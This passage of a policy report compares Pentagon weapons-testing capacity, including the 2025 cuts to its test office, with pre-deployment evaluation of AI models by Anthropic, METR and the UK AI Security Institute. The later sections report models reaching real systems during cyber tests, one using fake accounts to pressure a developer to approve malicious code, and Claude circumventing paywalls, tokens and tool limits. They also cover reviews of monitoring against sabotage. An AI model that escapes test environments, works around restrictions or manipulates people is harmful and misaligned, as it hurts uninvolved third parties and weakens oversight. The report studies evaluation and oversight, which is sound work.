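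Testers of autonomous software may not know what to test for, whereas testers of conventional weapons can usually start from performance figures that officials set during design. The National Academies committee explains that most deployed models give the same output for the same input, but that noise and gaps in sensor data can still make them fail in unexpected ways. A requirement might reject a useful model if it is too narrow or pass a dangerous one if it is too broad.

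In a rough sorting, about six of the summary's 15 numbered findings concern gaps in method or knowledge, five concern organization, and four fit neither group well. Only about five of the 18 recommendations ask mainly for research or new test methods. The committee evidently found it easier to recommend changes in organization, as auditors do, even though its findings concerned method at least as often.

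The National Academies committee's account of DOT&E is the most direct challenge to the capacity claim. The committee wrote that the office lacked the resources and expertise to carry out its plans for AI testing, "nor is the necessary foundational knowledge available". A DOT&E official told the committee that the office's proven test designs were insufficient for AI and that it had no equally proven replacements. He also asked how much testing would be enough for a system that learns. If the committee was right, hiring more staff for the office in 2023 would have removed only part of the obstacle.

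The *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) by the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, covers weapons testing in general. It gives more support to the claim that institutional capacity limits testing. Four of its nine findings concern digital engineering, infrastructure, a trained workforce and the organization of oversight. The board thought the existing process had worked well for complex military systems but was under strain from software and faster-moving adversaries.

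On new technologies, the board departs from the claim that capacity is the limit. It examined hypersonic weapons, directed-energy weapons such as lasers, and AI, and concluded that test methods must mature alongside each technology. This implies that early versions of a technology may arrive before anyone knows how to test them properly. This gap in technique could be temporary, as with the F-35's simulator, but only if someone starts developing the methods early. According to GAO, a DOT&E official said the test community already knew about the issues the board's report raised. If so, something other than ignorance of the problems held the Pentagon back.

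*Safe and Effective* (2025), Josh Wallin's CNAS report on military AI, makes eight recommendations, four on developing systems and four on testing them. Most call for better organization. Contracts should require developers to disclose which parts of a system use AI, so that testers do not overlook any. The Pentagon should give testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools, because projects now risk building the same tools separately. It should also revise its safety rules for tests, since an uncrewed aircraft endangers fewer people in a crash than a piloted one. That change could allow more test flights on the same budget.

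The recommendation most directly about technique is that officials and engineers turn principles such as "equitability" into quantities that testers can measure. At the report's launch, covered by Air & Space Forces Magazine, Wallin also asked how autonomous systems will work together once human operators play a smaller part. Jack Shanahan, also at the launch, said that nobody tests better than the US military but that it was not yet well prepared for AI. He worried that competition with China would tempt officials to cut testing short, a temptation that more capacity would not remove.

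Events since the National Academies' report provide a partial check on these views. One of the committee's organizational findings was that DOT&E had published no formal guidance on testing AI. The Pentagon filled that gap within about two years with a manual and a guidebook. But the manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, and the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* describes the methods and tools that AI requires as "still emerging". The Pentagon had the staff and authority to write guidance, but it still had no procedures to prescribe for some of the most capable kinds of AI.

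## Staff, money and test ranges, before and after the 2025 cuts

Nearly 10,000 people, about 80 percent of them civilians, work in defense test and evaluation, according to the Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Workforce Report* (2025). They would carry out any new procedure for testing AI weapons, using ranges and simulators that often lag behind the weapons. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to DOT&E, the small office that oversees their work. Testing methods did not change that month, so the cuts can show what happens when an organization loses capacity while its technique stays the same.

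### What ten thousand testers learn

Testing is the third smallest of the seven professions in the Pentagon's acquisition workforce. Engineers are the largest group of civilian testers, followed by mathematicians and statisticians, administrative staff, and information technology managers. These job categories are a poor guide to software skill, since a software tester could belong to several of them.

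New testers have three years to earn the basic certificate, which takes 40 hours of online courses. The higher certificate adds 133 hours and has a five-year limit. None of the eight course descriptions mentions software, AI or autonomy.

The Department of Defense wants testers to learn such subjects through specialist credentials, each of which ends with a project or an assessment. In July 2025 only one of the 17 credentials, on statistical methods, was complete. Five were in development, one was in design, and ten were still being planned. The department's own courses are behind, though some testers have surely learned about AI at a university or on the job.

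Nobody seems to know whether 10,000 testers are enough. The workforce report mentions only as a future idea a "thorough gap analysis" that might cover headcounts and expected losses. DOT&E also plans to study how recent staff cuts have affected expertise across the department. It already says that testing AI requires more people who understand software integration and data analysis. It also says that the teams who play cyberattackers need more trained staff, as the F-35's canceled cyber tests suggest.

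The losses may have begun before 2025. GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026) found that 22 of the Pentagon's 40 components had planned reductions in civilian staff for at least one fiscal year between 2023 and 2025. Such general cuts are likely to reach testing because four in five testers are civilians. The department has a fund to attract people with scarce skills, which has historically provided about $10 million a year for recruitment, retention and relocation, and another $10 million for student loans. Testers share that money with people in other hard-to-fill civilian jobs.

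### Ranges for autonomous systems

In 2023 no military range was ready to test fully autonomous systems. Much was still missing two years later, judging by the requests in DOT&E's fiscal 2025 report. The office wants ranges where several unmanned systems can operate together in a safe area, with reserved radio frequencies, up-to-date stand-ins for enemy systems, and instruments that record how the machines affect a mission. It also wants a simulated range where testers can connect an autonomous system's real hardware and software to a realistic virtual battle.

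Open-air test ranges are already too small, and testers need a wide safety margin around a machine whose behavior they can't fully predict. According to DOT&E, American and enemy weapons now require far more airspace than is available, and the ranges need help negotiating with civil aviation authorities and industry to get more.

Most of these are shortages of capacity, since engineers know how to build instruments and officials know how to reserve airspace. Models of enemy weapons are harder to classify because they also depend on intelligence. DOT&E reports that rival countries develop weapons faster than the Pentagon can build validated, high-fidelity models of them.

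Even when Congress provides the money, new test capacity can take years to arrive, so a program manager who discovers a shortage a year before a test can do little about it. The Pentagon relies on two aging ships, the *Pacific Tracker* and *Pacific Collector*, to record missile flight tests. In fiscal 2025 the Missile Defense Agency received $530 million, enough to replace one ship and cover part of the cost of replacing the other. It expects the new ships to be fully operational in fiscal 2030 and 2031.

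Some capacity has also disappeared. The Army no longer has its own fighter aircraft to fly against air defense radars in tests, so it must borrow them from the other services. Funding for a detailed simulation of the whole missile defense system ended in fiscal 2024, though DOT&E still thinks the department needs one.

DOT&E exists to promote testing, so its requests are not a neutral measure of need. Its list has few prices and no order of priority, so a budget official couldn't use it to tell which purchase would prevent the most harm. DOT&E's check of program budgets in fiscal 2024 is more specific. In the 21 programs with a funding shortfall, it found that the missing money was mainly for flight-test instruments, live-fire trials and accredited imitations of enemy threats. These are much the same things it says the ranges lack.

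### The Pentagon's case for a smaller office

Hegseth gave his reasons for the cuts in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), a memo of less than two pages dated May 27. It cites an internal review that found redundant and non-essential functions in the office, including some not required by law, and says these affected the military's ability to field the best systems quickly.

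Hegseth ordered the office to perform its "core statutory function" with 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and no more than one senior executive. Within seven days, everyone else was to receive a layoff notice and go on leave, and contracting officers were to end all contractor support. The office could ask for contractors again after 60 days, subject to review by the deputy secretary. The memo projects savings of more than $300 million a year.

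The claim about non-statutory work is partly true. The office manages several programs that a department directive assigned to it, including one that develops software for choosing weapons against a target. Another team could run that program without weakening the independent review of weapons. But DOT&E's annual report of March 2026 still lists those programs among the office's responsibilities, so the cuts reduced the staff without clearly reducing the work as the memo envisaged.

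Supporters of the cuts also argue that the military services already do most of the testing and that faster fielding requires fewer checkpoints, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing*. Former test officials reply that independence matters most when a program is late and production money is at stake, because that is when the pressure to skip trials is greatest. Officials who spoke to CNN said the testing office is not redundant, because no other body independently examines equipment from all the services.

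Hegseth defended the wider policy in a November 2025 speech, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk" (quoted in Military Times, *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, 2026). This position is coherent, since delay leaves soldiers with older weapons. But it is a weaker reason for shrinking the test office, DOT&E, which cannot stop a program and whose reviews have rarely been the main cause of delay. Unstable software and a late simulator delayed the F-35, for example, and cutting DOT&E's staff would not have fixed either problem.

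The projected savings of $300 million a year are hard to check. They come to more than $3 million for each of the 96 posts that the memo eliminated, so most of the money must come from contracts and other spending rather than salaries. Terrill puts the cut at nearly 80 percent of the office's budget, which implies that the office had been spending somewhat less than $400 million a year. The savings equal about 0.02 percent of the $1.5 trillion defense budget proposed for 2027. Boeing set aside more than $300 million to repeat its Starliner flight. If the cuts allowed one more failure of that size each year, they would save nothing, but nobody has shown how many such failures the office prevents.

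The Pentagon has not published the internal review. In August 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth for any study behind the reorganization and the savings estimate. In their letter, which Warren's office published, they noted that the Pentagon had acknowledged that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting body, had a role in the review.

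### From 126 posts to 30, then 45

GAO audited the reorganization between January and June 2026. Before the memo, the office had 126 authorized civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. The memo cut the number of posts to 30. It later rose to 45, in January 2026 according to GAO but in September 2025 according to Military Times. The table gives GAO's breakdown.

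| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The last two columns match the totals that GAO reports elsewhere, but the first adds up to 89 rather than 126. Vacancies can't explain the difference, because 106 posts were filled. The most likely explanation is that the table leaves out parts of the office that no longer exist. Military Times reported that the reorganization abolished two directorates, one for networks, space and missile defense and the other for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. Neither has a row in the table, and together they could have held the missing 37 posts.

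That explanation is unconfirmed. GAO says the reorganization created the space and strategic warfare area, yet the table already lists 14 posts there in May 2025. GAO may have assigned some posts from the old directorates to the new area when it compiled the earlier figures. If so, only the remaining posts from those directorates are missing.

The recovery looks more complete against a smaller baseline. Forty-five posts are 36 percent of the 126 authorized before the memo, 42 percent of the 106 that were filled, and 51 percent of the 89 in the table. By all three measures, the office lost about half of its civilian capacity or more.

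The losses were uneven, and by January 2026 the cyber team had nearly all of its posts back, while the land warfare team had about a quarter of its posts. The department therefore protected one kind of expertise that software testing needs. It protected expertise in emerging technologies less, since one of the directorates it abolished covered them, and GAO found gaps in expertise on electronic warfare.

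The office also lost senior leadership posts. Its deputy directors had been senior executives, roughly equal in standing to two-star generals when they dealt with the services. The reorganization abolished their posts and gave their duties to *action officers*, who each follow particular weapons programs. This loss of authority reduces institutional capacity, because testers need generals to take their requests for more trials seriously. The office's director told GAO that he was trying to turn the deputy posts into supervisory ones of lower rank.

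### Two months without central test data

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center, kept the Pentagon's raw test data under contract. When work on its support contract stopped, action officers lost access to the central collection for about two months, close to the 60 days the office had to wait under the memo before requesting contractors again. Meanwhile, some of them were also trying to cover the programs of colleagues who had left. Cuts to secure workspace made it harder to work on classified programs.

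This is the clearest harm documented in the audit, and it was a direct result of the memo. The staff knew how to use the existing data but could not access them. Congress could prevent a repeat by funding a government-run repository, an option GAO raised but did not formally recommend.

### Fewer programs under oversight

DOT&E's oversight list had between 237 and 266 programs from fiscal 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in a single year. In an ordinary year the list changes without shrinking much. In fiscal 2024, for example, the office added 25 systems and removed 26.

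Part of the drop is bookkeeping, because DOT&E reviewed the whole list in fiscal 2025 and merged some entries to match how it was already overseeing them. Other programs came off the list because they had finished testing, had been canceled or, in DOT&E's judgment, no longer needed oversight. GAO's published table gives only the totals, so it doesn't show how many of the 92 lost entries were programs that still needed oversight. Warren and Norcross asked what part the staff cuts had played and whether the services or defense companies had helped choose which programs to drop.

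Each remaining person probably had more to do, even though the office had fewer programs to oversee. In fiscal 2024 it had 2.1 programs for each of its 126 authorized civilian posts. By June 2025 it had 173 programs and 30 posts, or 5.8 programs per post. The ratio fell to 3.8 once the office had 45 posts. If the right starting figure is 89 posts rather than 126, the workload rose only from 3.0 to 3.8 programs per post. These ratios are rough because they include administrative staff and leave out military personnel. Action officers told GAO that they had received more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both.

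In February 2026, the office's oversight list included only 15 of the roughly 110 fast-track programs on the middle tier. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to expand its oversight of these programs. Action officers worried that the services could use the fast track to avoid operational and live-fire tests that the law would otherwise require.

The cuts may not be the main reason for this gap. GAO published no comparable share from before May 2025, and the law does not explicitly give DOT&E oversight of these programs. DOT&E reviewed test strategies for nearly half of them in fiscal 2024, but reviewing a strategy takes less work than following a program for years. A larger staff would help only if the office also had clear authority to oversee the programs, and GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to grant it.

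### More test plans approved by fewer people

The office's output held up well in the year of the cuts. A supporter of the reorganization could reasonably cite these figures from DOT&E's annual reports as evidence that the office had been overstaffed.

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Test plans approved | 65 | 87 |
| Master plans and test strategies approved | 24 | 28 |
| Reports published | 47 | 43 |
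| Reports evaluating a system | 29 | 28 |
| Special reports and reports for Congress | 17 | 14 |

These totals are a poor test of the cuts because the office had its full staff for the first eight months of fiscal 2025, which began in October 2024. If the cuts had halved its rate of publication for the last four months, the yearly total would have fallen by only a sixth, from 47 reports to about 39. The actual total was 43, and yearly counts of this size can easily vary by six or seven through chance. The totals are therefore consistent both with no loss of productivity after the cuts and with a loss of half.

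The increase in approved test plans is also less striking than it looks. If plans arrive independently and the underlying rate is the same in both years, a difference of at least 22 would occur by chance about one time in eleven. The number of approved plans also depends on how many programs are ready for testing, which the office does not control.

The number of approvals in the annual report doesn't show how carefully the office reviewed each plan. An action officer with twice as many plans to read might miss a weak simulation or a missing threat and still approve the plan. The approval rate doesn't help either, because it was already close to 100 percent before the cuts. The share of tests that the office graded adequate didn't change much, but an overworked office might also grade less strictly.

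Much of the office's work does not appear in these totals. Action officers watch trials, question data and persuade program managers to change plans before submitting them. A busy office would probably keep up with the approvals the law requires and spend less time on this informal work. If it did, the totals would look steady while the office found fewer problems.

The fiscal 2026 report will be the first to cover a full year with the smaller staff. The office should publish fewer reports because it oversees a third fewer programs, so a lower count would not by itself show that its work had gotten worse.

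### What the audit can and cannot show

GAO's account of the office is well supported. The number of posts, the length of the list and the loss of data access are on record, and the auditors judged the staffing data reliable enough for their purpose. The evidence that weapons testing has become worse is much weaker. Military Times notes that the audit identifies a risk but no confirmed case of a weapon reaching troops with a fault that the office missed.

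Many of the warnings come from action officers. They are well placed to know whether they understand the programs assigned to them, but they had just lost colleagues and had reason to want the posts restored. GAO also interviewed officials from the deputy secretary's office and the department's personnel service, and the Pentagon responded to the draft only with technical comments. GAO's published summary doesn't include an independent measure of review quality, such as a second expert's assessment of a sample of plans approved before and after the cuts.

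The comparison also lacks a control group, because no similar test office kept its staff over the same period. Several other things also changed. In November 2025 Hegseth announced an overhaul of the whole buying system, and the following month Congress created a pathway that exempts some programs from the usual plans and tests. Warren and Norcross also refer to cuts in the services' own testing. If faults become more common in new weapons, it will be difficult to tell which of these changes was responsible.

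Too little time has passed for many faults to appear. The audit ended about 13 months after the memo, and major programs are now expected to take about 12 years to deliver a first capability. A weakness that an early test plan missed in the summer of 2025 might not be found until the weapon's operational trials or its use in war.

Researchers could learn more by tracking the programs that left the oversight list and comparing their faults in service with those of programs that stayed. The comparison would be imperfect because the office presumably dropped the programs that worried it least. It would also lack data, since the office no longer publishes independent evaluations of the programs it dropped.

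The cuts give the capacity claim some support because they show that an organization can, within weeks, lose the ability to do work it knows how to do. But DOT&E oversees tests that others run, and most of the Pentagon's nearly 10,000 testers work elsewhere. If weapons testing turns out to be as good as before, that would suggest that this layer of oversight mattered less than its defenders believe, but not that money and staff are unimportant to the people who carry out the tests.

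Critics suspect that the administration cut the test office to reduce scrutiny of Golden Dome, its planned missile defense system. Gabe Murphy of the watchdog group Taxpayers for Common Sense told Terrill that it was "suspicious" to gut the office before proposing a huge increase in military spending. According to CNN, the Pentagon said the cuts had nothing to do with Golden Dome and were meant to remove redundancy. No public document settles the matter. If the critics are right, the staff shortage is real but results from officials' reluctance to hear bad news, and restoring the posts would not change that reluctance.

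### Congress requires enough money

Congress responded with section 904 of the defense act for fiscal 2026. As quoted by Senator Warren's office, the section requires the Secretary of Defense to ensure that the test office's annual budget request "is sufficient to enable the Director to fulfill the duties and responsibilities" that the law assigns. The request must also cover contracts with federally funded research centers such as the Institute for Defense Analyses, whose absence had cut off the data.

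The section has two weaknesses. It governs what the Pentagon requests, but Congress still decides what to provide. It also sets no minimum for staff or funding, so a secretary who believes 30 people can do the job could call a small request sufficient. Warren and Norcross think GAO's audit shows that the requirement is not being met.

According to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*, the administration has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for fiscal 2027. The article doesn't give the baseline, so this may overlap with the cut of nearly 80 percent that followed the memo. Either way, the proposal is hard to reconcile with section 904 unless the office's legal duties now cost much less to perform.

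In a statement accompanying its 2026 spending law, Congress also told the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganization had affected testing. The office had not submitted that report by May 2026. In June, GAO found that the office was analyzing its workforce and workload, more than a year after the memo set the number of posts.

### The annual reports leave the public website

In July 2026, the office's director, Amy Henninger, ordered its annual reports removed from the public website, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which cites Bloomberg. The Pentagon moved them to a network that requires a military access card, which people can get only after an FBI background check.

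The official reason is that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered, unclassified facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. This is plausible, because the reports describe which weapons fail under cyberattack, which threats the ranges cannot imitate and which aircraft lack instruments, and an AI system could search all 25 years of them in minutes. But any serious adversary has had years to copy the old reports, which were still reachable online weeks later, so restricting future reports would protect more information than hiding old ones.

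Withholding the annual report from the public would conflict with the law. One statute requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version that can be distributed without controls. Another, which POGO cites, requires the Pentagon to post reports of this kind on a public website. POGO concludes that the removal appears to violate federal law. An official who spoke to Responsible Statecraft did not say whether future reports would be public.

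The department had already moved to mark the reports as controlled information under the Biden administration, but gave up the plan after public criticism. In July 2026 it also blocked the release of a GAO report on the F-35, saying it contained controlled information. Outsiders get most of what they know about the aircraft's testing from GAO and DOT&E. If both were restricted, they would depend largely on what the program office and Lockheed Martin choose to publish.

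Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports and answer 26 questions by August 26, 2026. No public reply is known, and no one has announced that the links will return. If the fiscal 2026 report stays restricted to access-card holders, people outside the government will not see how the office performed in its first full year with a reduced staff.

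## How AI models are evaluated before release

American AI companies test their own models before release, and no office like DOT&E has to approve their test plans first. They also invite governments and outside groups to test some models or check the companies' reasoning about risk, mostly on terms the companies set. A *pre-deployment evaluation* can cover what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards block misuse. Many of the shortfalls that became known in 2026 were in capacity, and these were often very ordinary. But evaluators had no method for answering a few central questions, a problem that was rare in the weapons programs.

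Most of the detailed public evidence concerns Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, because it has published accounts of its own incidents and let outsiders publish reviews. This imbalance in the evidence doesn't show whether its competitors test better or worse.

### Who does the testing

A developer's own testing of its model is the closest parallel to developmental testing. Anthropic publishes a *system card*, a long summary of test results, with each release. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers how the models respond to requests that break the company's rules, whether they cheat to get credit for a task, and how safely they write code and operate a computer. It was the first to include a detailed assessment of *alignment*, meaning how closely a model's behavior matches what its developers intend.

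Governments test some models too. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the British science department, has three years' experience of this. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute says it hopes to help the industry agree on practices that could later become formal standards, and that it does not want to impose requirements on developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation does similar work in the United States (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, 2026). By October 2026, UK AISI was naming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence as a partner, which may be the same US body under a new name.

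METR is a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a four-week pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. They gave METR their best internal models, the models' raw reasoning and other non-public information. METR's June progress report (2026) also lists a pre-deployment evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

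Figures on staff, time and money are scarce for all of these evaluators. Some of the fullest, on Anthropic's arrangements, come from the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, spent two months reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 report on chemical and biological risks. It received the unredacted report and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions. The consulting firm Accenture is also becoming an evaluator, and it and Anthropic each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on testing models and safeguards. Together that is about $400 million a year, roughly what DOT&E seems to have spent before the 2025 cuts.

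Anthropic thinks the money for outside evaluation should eventually come from a pooled fund or from governments. Neither source exists yet, so Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Accenture is too big to depend on one client but still has a reason to keep Anthropic happy. Anthropic is talking with METR and other nonprofits about a trial in which the nonprofits would use their own money.

### What outsiders see and may publish

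The terms of access changed quickly during 2026, as four reviews of Anthropic's work show.

| Review | What the evaluators saw | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, on chemical and biological risk, July | Unredacted report and 110 extra pages | Could veto or redact |
| METR, on misalignment, October | Internal version of the risk report only | Could veto or redact, but did neither |
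| METR, on automated research, November | Private report and extensive internal data | Could redact, and removed most of the key evidence |
| METR's embedded team, from October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk team sees | No veto; may redact set categories |

The six-person embedded team has company hardware and office space, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes its access as "employee-like". According to 春夏冬, the team does not normally see customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators also work with its competitors and could leak it by accident, and because it is rarely relevant to risk. Anthropic makes the final decision on whether a passage falls into a category it may redact, but METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the redaction was justified.

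In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and isn't independent enough. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

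The point about authority is the hardest to answer, because Congress gave DOT&E's director a legal right to see any record the work requires, while METR sees Anthropic's records because Anthropic agreed to it. This is a shortfall in capacity that a legislature could fix. METR has published several conclusions that Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed, which weakens the charge that METR isn't independent.

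### Two releases of Claude Opus

Anthropic's safety policy calls for stricter safeguards once a model passes a set level of ability to help someone develop or acquire chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. When the company launched Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not determined from its tests whether the model had passed that level. It applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, which made the model refuse a narrow set of topics and made its weights (the numbers that make up the model) harder to steal.

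Under the sorting rule, this could be a shortfall of either capacity or technique, because a longer test might or might not have settled the question. Anthropic responded sensibly in either case by treating a missing answer as a bad one. The Navy did not do this when it fielded the Triton drone without operational tests.

The outside review of Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 took longer than the decisions it was meant to inform. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on the risk that the model would sabotage its users' work, along with other materials, on March 3. In a second review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report, dated February, did not adequately support its conclusion that the model posed little risk of catastrophe by automating AI research. Anthropic planned changes, and METR issued an updated review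 to account for them in May, more than two months after the report's date. More staff or an earlier start could have shortened the wait, so it counts as a capacity shortfall.

Neither organization knew at the time that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorized access to someone else's computer system during a cybersecurity evaluation in January 2026. Anthropic discovered this in August.

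### Mythos 5 and the open internet

Cybersecurity evaluations measure how well a model can attack computer systems. In the usual exercise, called capture the flag, the model tries to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Evaluators switch off the safeguards that would block such attacks in a released product, because otherwise they would be measuring the safeguards. Without those safeguards, the model should run in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment from which it can't reach real systems.

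On July 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that this isolation had failed. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5, an internal research model and others gained unauthorized access to real systems during pre-deployment tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet. In one case, the fictional target shared its name with a real website.

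Anthropic first found three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of evaluations in which it believed Claude could have gone online. An AI agent did the search and missed a set of transcripts. Staff found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6, only while gathering files to show METR. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched about 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and had Claude review those. It found nothing else as serious.

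The UK institute's test of Mythos 5 went wrong in a different way, because the institute had deliberately connected the model to the internet. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute wanted to give the model the tools a real attacker would have. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one of those runs, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

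A fault that appears in a fifth of runs takes only about a dozen runs to find, so the evaluation worked in the sense that the institute learned something important about the model. But some of the burden fell on people who had not agreed to take part. The rate may also be a poor guide to other settings. Anthropic's first scan found only three incidents in 141,000 transcripts, though the two figures aren't directly comparable, because an incident can span several runs and the models in Anthropic's tests had been told they were offline.

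Both organizations paused their riskiest cyber tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on the environment's configuration as a single layer of defense. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterward. When it tightened security in the spring, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

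Anthropic now asks outside testers who work with unprotected models to follow a set of practices:

- They check before every evaluation that the sandbox has no route to the internet.
- They have the model try to escape under close supervision first, so that they can patch the holes.
- They confirm that the exercise can be solved, because a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around it.
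- They tell the model what it may and may not touch, and stop the run if it strays.

Checking that a sandbox is closed is a basic step that requires no new discovery, so under the sorting rule the July incidents were a capacity shortfall. The institute's lack of live monitoring was also a capacity shortfall. The institute added monitoring and tighter internet controls, reconsidered the design of its tests, and had resumed most of its evaluations by October 1. OpenAI's models, by contrast, had escaped from a sealed sandbox through a previously unknown flaw, which no checklist would have listed.

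People disagreed about how much the model was to blame. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, about a letter Anthropic sent to Congress. The letter called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Anthropic later retreated from this claim, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. In its August account, Anthropic blames operational security but also two faults in the models, which explained away evidence that the systems were real and were willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The faults in the models matter more for release decisions because a customer's systems are always connected to the internet.

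### METR's review of the August risk report

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months in addition to its system cards. The August 2026 edition is 186 pages long and mainly concerns Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the edition's coverage ended on July 15, a month before publication. Because companies use models internally before they sell them, such a report can cover risks that begin before any pre-release test of the finished product.

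In the misalignment section of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models probably can't do serious harm unnoticed, that the misbehavior it knows about would cause little harm, and that severe misbehavior it doesn't know about is unlikely. If any of these claims is wrong, it expects monitoring and other safeguards to limit the damage. It concludes that the risk of catastrophe is low, up from "very low" in the previous report.

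Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), writing for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave little credit to the safeguards or the training in good behavior, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

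The reviewers had several specific doubts, which 春夏冬 summarizes. They considered one benchmark a poor proxy for the ability Anthropic used it to measure. Anthropic had also argued that there was unlikely to be unknown, serious misbehavior confined to particular situations, but some of the year's incidents seemed to be of this kind, which weakened the argument. The unpublished version of the report contained examples of worrying conduct and of how the monitoring had responded. After reading them, the reviewers thought that two kinds of sabotage of safety research were more likely, and the monitoring weaker, than the public evidence suggested. They recommended that Anthropic publish four of the redacted items.

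The reviewers called their work "relatively lightweight". They had read only the internal report and had no access to Anthropic's systems. They mainly recommended that a team attack the monitoring from end to end to see what it would miss. Such red-teaming is a known method, so its absence is a capacity shortfall. They also asked Anthropic to add to its list of risks the possibility that its models might corrupt the company's own decisions about safety.

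An argument based on limited capability holds only while capability stays limited. A weapons tester can expect a tank's grade to apply to the same tank next year. But if METR is right, the low rating for the models of July 2026 is almost no guide to those of July 2027, and Anthropic will need either better safeguards or better evidence about them before then.

A similar weakness appeared in November, when METR published two more documents. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have passed the capability level that Anthropic uses as an early warning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) rests on far more internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative,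 saying that it could help competitors. METR was free to state its broad conclusions, and it described what was missing. However, much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one reading, and outsiders can't test other readings without seeing it. Their access to data is the limit here, though Anthropic's reason for the redactions is fair, and DOT&E's classified reports raise the same problem.

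### Unintended actions on real websites

On October 9, Anthropic described four kinds of cases from a wider set in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on someone's server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of a web-fetching tool. In most cases, it had worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped.

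Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified them, briefed the White House, and withheld details that might expose weaknesses in their systems. It regards these cases as much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents and says they had minimal real-world effect. Few people could check Anthropic's judgment, since it has not named the organizations.

The company then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This was a quick fix for a lack of capacity, since the company had let models act on real websites without monitoring them closely enough. But many customers use Claude to search the web and fill in forms, and an evaluation without internet access can't show how it will do those things on real sites. The Pentagon's cyber testers face a similar tradeoff when they must avoid attacks that could damage a live network. Engineers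 can build copies of websites for testing, but the more a copy differs from the original, the more likely a model is to identify it as a copy.

### Models that recognize a test

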